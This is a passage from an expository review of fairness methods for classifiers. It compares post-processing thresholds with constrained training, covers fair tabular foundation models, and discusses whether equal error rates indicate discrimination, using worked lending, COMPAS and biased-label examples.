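Most of the failures with large gaps come from the way Narla measured the gap or fitted the thresholds. For demographic parity, four of the five failures were in COMPAS and census data, where groups with very few test records determined the largest gap. Among groups with at least 30 test records, 13 of the 14 large gaps narrowed. With gradient boosting on the census data, for instance, the gap grew from 0.302 to 0.373 across all groups but fell from 0.302 to 0.078 among these larger groups. The fifth failure was the random forest that had memorised its training data, and fitting the thresholds on held-out records eliminated it. Under equalized odds, both failures with large gaps were also random forests.

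Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by keeping only the largest groups and fitting thresholds on validation sets that mostly held hundreds of thousands of people. Thresholds fitted on smaller samples become unreliable, and Jiang and Dobriban also found the fitting step highly sensitive to noise in their post-processing experiments.

The failures with small gaps have a different cause. In one of the three under demographic parity, the gap barely grew, from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two were in agricultural lending, where the groups are types of business. With gradient boosting, the gap there grew from 0.009 to 0.031. Before the correction, the model predicted default for about 2% of borrowers, so the groups' rates couldn't be far apart. Narla had ThresholdOptimizer maximise balanced accuracy, which gives rare defaults much more weight. The corrected model predicted default for 16% to 19%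 of borrowers in each group, which left more room for a gap. In consumer lending, the same objective raised the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40%.

It is therefore unclear whether the constraint caused these wider gaps or the loss of accuracy, which reached 16 percentage points on the law-school data. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model that maximises balanced accuracy, which the study didn't include.

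This single-author study covers few cases, particularly few with small gaps. It includes no competing fairness method, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim that post-processing matches the alternatives. Its practical advice is still sound. A developer should measure the gap before correcting it, then measure it again on new people and on groups large enough to judge the result.

### Combining the two kinds of method

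There are theoretical reasons to train under a constraint first and then post-process on fresh data. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar combination on census data and on ENEM, a data set from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They trained with their own method until the equalized-odds gap fell below a threshold set between 0.10 and 0.20, then applied their own post-processing method.

The combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but its results were usually between theirs. If the original score is already good, as it seems to be on census data, constrained training has no serious failure to prevent, so its extra computation brings no benefit. The experiment didn't test the case where the family of models is too narrow, which is when, in theory, two steps are preferable.

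### Tabular foundation models

Since about 2022, a new kind of model, the *tabular foundation model*, has challenged gradient boosting on tables. It trains once on a huge number of data sets, many of them artificial. A bank can then give it a table of past borrowers and a list of new applicants, and it predicts who will repay without further training. TabPFN is the best-known example.

These models are a problem for the reductions approach, which depends on retraining. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into the original training instead. Their model, FairTFM, learns to predict the label while hiding information about whichever column the user marks as the protected attribute. It doesn't need to know which groups new applicants belong to.

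The experiments covered 120 census tasks, made from five outcomes, eight states and three attributes (sex, race and age). The ordinary foundation models were the most accurate but had some of the largest gaps between groups. Compared with the strongest of these models, FairTFM had gaps 32% to 75% smaller and accuracy 2% to 11% lower.

On one of these outcomes, income in Alabama, they also ran exponentiated gradient with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, at slacks from 0.01 to 1. The result depended on the attribute:

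- For sex, FairTFM matched or beat exponentiated gradient on the error-rate gaps.
- For race, where every method left larger gaps, it was competitive, especially at the low end of the range.
- For age, exponentiated gradient had the better trade-off between accuracy and error rates, while FairTFM kept up only on acceptance rates.

The result for age fits how FairTFM works. Hiding all information about age pushes a model towards equal acceptance rates, whereas exponentiated gradient can target error rates directly.

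On 12 further tasks from other sources, exponentiated gradient reduced the AUC of XGBoost from 0.803 to about 0.70, while the mildest version of FairTFM in that comparison stayed at 0.803. The drop reflects coarser ranking more than worse decisions, because exponentiated gradient's mixture of yes-or-no classifiers gives many people the same chance of acceptance.

The comparison with exponentiated gradient doesn't include post-processing. Kenfack and colleagues consider the older fairness methods a poor fit for foundation models, because those methods often assume access to the training process or to calibrated outputs. But a bank that knows its applicants' groups could leave the model unchanged and fit thresholds for each group to the model's scores. If Cruz and Hardt's finding carries over, the most accurate foundation model would be the best one to start from, even though its gaps are among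 the largest. A bank that can't use the groups would choose between FairTFM and exponentiated gradient, and neither was consistently better.

Other research on these models leaves the same question open. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests methods that change the data given to the model, and finds that TabPFN generally offers better trade-offs than two competitors. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) examines TabPFN's gaps when no fairness method is applied.

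### Images, text and language models

Cruz and Hardt left images and text to future work, and none of the later comparisons described above covers them. The study of closed language models mentioned earlier shows that post-processing can be applied to such models.

Results are likely to differ on such data. A network that classifies photographs may be much further from Bayes-optimal than gradient boosting is on tables, especially for a group that rarely appears in its training data. Constrained training could in principle make the network learn the features it is missing. But large networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly, so a constraint may be satisfied on those examples and still have little effect on predictions for new people. Fitting thresholds on held-out examples would avoid that problem.

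Computing requirements would also limit a direct comparison, because exponentiated gradient might have to train a network dozens of times. That is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Researchers could instead apply exponentiated gradient to a small classifier whose features are the large model's internal representation of each text, and compare the result with post-processing the same classifier's score. This would show which method makes better use of the representation, but not whether fairness constraints could have improved the representation itself.

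## What equal error rates show about discrimination

Experiments can show which method equalises error rates with the least loss of accuracy, but not whether unequal rates are a sign of discrimination or whether a bank ought to remove them. Those answers depend on a moral argument, and on facts about applicants and labels that can't be inferred from the error rates.

### The argument for equal error rates

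Hardt and colleagues describe their method as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. For equal opportunity, the argument has three premises:

1. A wrong refusal is a burden on the applicant.
2. People who would repay are equally deserving of a loan, so they should have the same chance of getting one in every group.
3. The bank turns some of them away because it predicts imperfectly. The bank can improve its predictions and the applicants can't, so the bank should bear the cost.

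The premise about burdens supports equal false positive rates only where a wrong acceptance also harms the person. Loans are a mixed case, because a borrower who defaults ends up with debts and a damaged credit record but has had the use of the money.

The premise about desert requires more than equal opportunity, which equalises only the group averages. When the bank equalises TPRs with a threshold for each group, both groups have a TPR of 0.8, but the 120 good borrowers in band C of group 1 have no chance of a loan. A defender can accept this and say that some good borrowers will always lose out, but that these losses shouldn't fall mainly on a group that already has less. That defence relies on the history of the groups as well as on what each applicant deserves.

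The premise about who should bear the harm of inaccurate predictions works best when the bank can improve them. If it can't, the correction may just shift part of that harm to good borrowers in the other group, which is the levelling-down problem.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

Hardt et al. prove that error rates can't show whether a score discriminates. They call a test *oblivious* if it uses only the group, the label, and the score or decision. Equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. The proof describes two situations that seem morally different but produce identical data for any oblivious test.

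In both situations, each group makes up half the population. The paper codes the groups as A = 1 and A = −1, repayment as Y = 1, and default as Y = −1.

In the *profiling* situation, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second repay, for reasons the file doesn't show. The file reveals the person's group, perhaps through the language spoken at home. It also contains a financial record, X₂, which equals Y plus random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score is

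R* = A + X₂

Two people with the same financial record therefore get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

In the *income* situation, group membership affects income, X₃, and the chance of repaying depends only on income:

Pr(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X₃))

In the first group, 88% of incomes come from a bell curve centred on 2 and 12% from one centred on 0. In the second group, 88% come from a bell curve centred on −2 and 12% from one centred on 0. The most accurate score is R* = X₃, and knowing the group does not improve it.

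The joint distribution of score, group and label is the same in both situations. In the profiling situation, scores in the first group are centred on 1 + 1 = 2 for people who repay and on 1 − 1 = 0 for those who default. Since 88% repay, the scores have the same distribution as incomes in the other situation. The odds of repaying at a score of r are also exp(2r) in both groups and both situations.

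If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with R* above 0. The best rule under equalized odds accepts everyone with R* − A above 0, so the cutoff for R* is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second.

| Rule | First group (FPR, TPR) | Second group (FPR, TPR) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | (0.50, 0.98) | (0.02, 0.50) | 8% |
| Equalized odds | (0.16, 0.84) | (0.16, 0.84) | 16% |

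In the profiling situation, R* − A is just the financial record, so the correction removes group membership from the decision. In the income situation, the same correction adds group membership to a decision that had not used it. The bank now refuses people in the first group whose chance of repaying is as high as 88%, and accepts people in the second whose chance is as low as 12%. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

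An oblivious test must give the same result in both situations. Calibration has this limit too. In both situations, R* fails equalized odds but satisfies the looser version of calibration, because people with the same R* are equally likely to repay regardless of group.

Access to the features isn't enough either, because X₃ can equal A + X₂, so one data set could contain all the columns and fit both explanations. To tell which is right, the bank has to know what the columns mean and what causes what. For example, evidence that raising people's incomes makes them more likely to repay would support the income explanation.

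Hardt and colleagues consider the correction reasonable even in the income situation. Because prediction is uncertain, the score correlates more strongly with the group than repayment does (0.83 versus 0.76 in their constructed example). The correction lowers the score's correlation to 0.54, which more than offsets the excess. This could be fair compensation or a new injustice, depending on why the groups have different incomes, which the data don't show.

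### One standard and two distributions of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel's more fundamental objection is that a bank should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the protected attribute if it helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone. Error rates will still differ if the groups have different distributions of risk, and a bank that sets a different threshold for each group can have nearly equal error rates.

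For example, suppose a bank knows the true chance of repayment for 100 applicants in each of two groups:

| Chance of repaying | Group 1: applicants / would repay | Group 2: applicants / would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 / 36 | 10 / 9 |
| 60% | 30 / 18 | 20 / 12 |
| 20% | 30 / 6 | 70 / 14 |
| Total | 100 / 60 | 100 / 35 |

It could accept everyone whose chance is above 50%, or require a 75% chance from group 1 only:

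| Rule | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) | Group 2 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | (0.40, 0.90) | (0.14, 0.60) |
| 75% for group 1, 50% for group 2 | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.14, 0.60) |

Under the double standard, the bank refuses 30 people in group 1 while lending to people in group 2 who are equally likely to repay. An auditor who looked only at error rates would still approve of the double standard and object to the single one.

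Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A double standard affects people near the threshold, or margin, but error rates are averages that also include people far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same problem in the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose the best policy is to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. To detain equal shares of the people in each group who would not reoffend, judges would have to use thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in the 2018 paper swaps these thresholds, but that would widen the gap between the shares, and the paper's discussion of who is harmed fits the order given here.) The lower threshold would be too strict on white defendants, and the higher one might harm black communities by being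 too lenient, because victims of violence often know the offender.

In an expanded version from 2023, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors apply the argument to diabetes screening. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they consider testing everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Among people without diabetes, this rule tests 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans. Equalising these rates would mean testing some white people who don't need the test or missing some Asian people who do. They also prove that for almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the policy with the best expected results has unequal FPRs. But the theorem concerns exact equality, so it doesn't show that the gap will be large enough to matter.

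Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim that equal error rates give developers an incentive to improve predictions. In Broward County, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse prediction for black defendants did not explain their higher FPR. A developer could lower that FPR by making the predictions worse. When they merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave them the same average score, the FPRs became equal once the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This would satisfy a constraint on the FPR alone but violate equalized odds, because with such poor scores judges would also detain a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

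Changes in who enters the data can also lower an error rate without making anyone better off. Suppose 1,000 black defendants would not reoffend and judges detain 300 of them, an FPR of 30%. Police then arrest another 500 low-risk black people for minor drug offences. If none of them would reoffend and judges release them all, the FPR falls to 20%, even though heavier policing has made the group worse off.

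Defenders of equal error rates can reply that different distributions of risk produce a gap only because the bank is uncertain who will repay, since a perfect predictor would leave no gap. With a single threshold, this uncertainty leads the bank to refuse loans to 6 of the 60 good borrowers in group 1 and 14 of the 35 in group 2. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people who look equally risky to the bank, while defenders of equal error rates compare people who turn out to be equally reliable. The single threshold treats people equally in the first sense but not in the second, and the choice between the two senses can't be settled by collecting more data.

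The fairness of a single threshold also depends on the information used to produce the scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and give the example of a bank that judges applicants by postcode alone. Its scores could be calibrated for both races and still exclude creditworthy black applicants in poor areas. They recommend using better information rather than equalising the rates. But in the profiling situation described by Hardt and colleagues, one threshold on the most accurate score would pass Corbett-Davies and Goel's test, even though the score penalises people for their group.

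Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow exceptions to the single threshold, such as when a society wants different lending standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. They argue that policymakers should then weigh those benefits directly, because equal error rates may not produce them.

### When the labels are biased

The arguments on both sides of this dispute depend on accurate labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of minor drug offences, for which police arrest black offenders at a higher rate than white offenders. A model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that black people reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less affected by this disparity.

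A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for bias in the training labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give conditions under which training on biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier for the true labels.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 500 in group 2. Half of each group have strong files and half have weak ones. In both groups, 80% of people with strong files repay and 20% of people with weak files do. The best rule accepts the strong files and makes 300 errors. However, the bank's records wrongly list half of the good borrowers in group 2 as defaulters, regardless of their files:

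| Group 2 | Truth: repay / default | Records: repay / default |
|---|---|---|
| Strong file | 200 / 50 | 100 / 150 |
| Weak file | 50 / 200 | 25 / 225 |

Without a constraint, training on these records produces a classifier that refuses everyone in group 2, because even borrowers with strong files there seem to default more often than not. This violates equal opportunity, since the TPR is 0.8 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity even in the faulty records, with TPRs of 400/500 and 100/125 (both 0.8), because the records hide the same share of good borrowers with strong files as with weak ones. It also has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies the constraint.

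| Rule | Errors in the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 325 (21.7%) | 450 (30%) |
| Equal opportunity | 375 (25%) | 300 (20%) |

A developer who tested both rules on the bank's records would conclude that fairness reduces accuracy, when it actually improves accuracy. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, discuss this problem and cite simulations by Wick and co-authors in which fairness and accuracy improved together when measured against fair labels. Leininger and co-authors adjust the data to approximate a world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal in that world by definition, so the result depends on accepting that group differences are unjust and on knowing what causes them.

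Either of the two standard methods could find the best rule here, provided that post-processing starts from the score and not from yes-or-no decisions.

When the only bias is wrong labels, the condition for recovery is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is group 2's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate and ν is the share of group 2's good borrowers whom the records list as defaulters. If group 2 is at most a third of the population and η is below one quarter, the condition holds for any ν below 1. Group 1's accurate labels then make it too costly to refuse everyone in both groups.

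If the condition fails, the constraint makes things worse. Suppose group 2 also had 1,000 applicants and the records hid 90% of its good borrowers. Refusing everyone would then give 550 recorded errors, compared with 670 for the best rule, so the constrained classifier would refuse all 2,000 applicants. Group 1 would lose its loans without any benefit to group 2.

Recovering the best classifier from biased data also requires that this classifier accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in both, which implies equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some settings. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution and any family of classifiers, but still assumes that the best classifier is fair and robust.

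The most fragile assumption is that errors in the labels are unrelated to what is in the file. Suppose the bank with 1,000 and 500 applicants used to refuse everyone in group 2 with a weak file and recorded them all as defaulters. The 50 good borrowers with weak files are then mislabelled, and only the 200 with strong files are recorded as good borrowers. Accepting all applicants with strong files and no others still gives a true TPR of 0.8 in both groups, but the TPR calculated from the records is 1 in group 2.

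Under equal opportunity, group 2 therefore counts as the favoured group. Ordinary training would have found the best rule, but the constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors rejects a random fifth of group 2's strong files. That denies loans to 50 people, 40 of whom would repay, and lowers the group's true TPR to 0.64. The recorded TPRs are equal, but the constraint has created a true gap of 0.16 between the groups.

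Equalized odds is more vulnerable to wrong labels than equal opportunity. In the first example, accepting the strong files gives a recorded FPR of 0.2 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 2, because many of group 2's recorded defaulters are actually good borrowers. This is the best rule, but it violates equalized odds on the recorded labels. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds on those labels makes worse decisions in group 1 to match group 2's recorded error rates, and makes 400 errors when judged by the true labels. If good borrowers from group 2 are missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity. A developer therefore has to know how the data are wrong before choosing a constraint to correct for it.

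### Diagnosis or remedy

A bank can measure the gap in error rates without equalising them. Cruz and Hardt, who take no side on whether error rates should be equal, attribute to Barocas and co-authors the view that error rates should be "a diagnostic, not a locus of intervention". On this view, a gap is a reason to look for its cause. The bank in the earlier sections, with TPRs of 0.8 and 0.6 at the same FPR, would check whether its files on group 2 contain too little information, whether its labels are wrong and whether it has enough past borrowers from that group. These problems need different solutions, and post-processing solves none of them. It also hides them, because later audits of the decisions will show no gap even though the score is as poor as before.

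If the bank looks for the cause of the unequal error rates without equalising them, it will keep refusing two in five good borrowers in group 2 until it fixes that cause, and it may have little financial reason to hurry. This is the strongest reason to equalise the rates in the meantime, at least when the labels are reliable.

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that a gap in error rates is useful even for diagnosis, because it depends heavily on how risk is distributed. Their objection is weaker when a system recognises something already present instead of predicting an uncertain future. If a face recognition system misidentifies people from one group more often, no difference in creditworthiness or risk can justify the gap, and poor training data or a poor model is a more likely explanation.

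Hardt and colleagues offer equalized odds as both a measure of discrimination and a remedy for it, but they warn that satisfying it is not conclusive "proof of fairness" and that violating it doesn't prove unfairness. They see it as a way to find possible problems, which people who know the field should then investigate. For a lender, that would include finding out why one group repays less often, and whether the lender's score reflects income or the language people speak at home.
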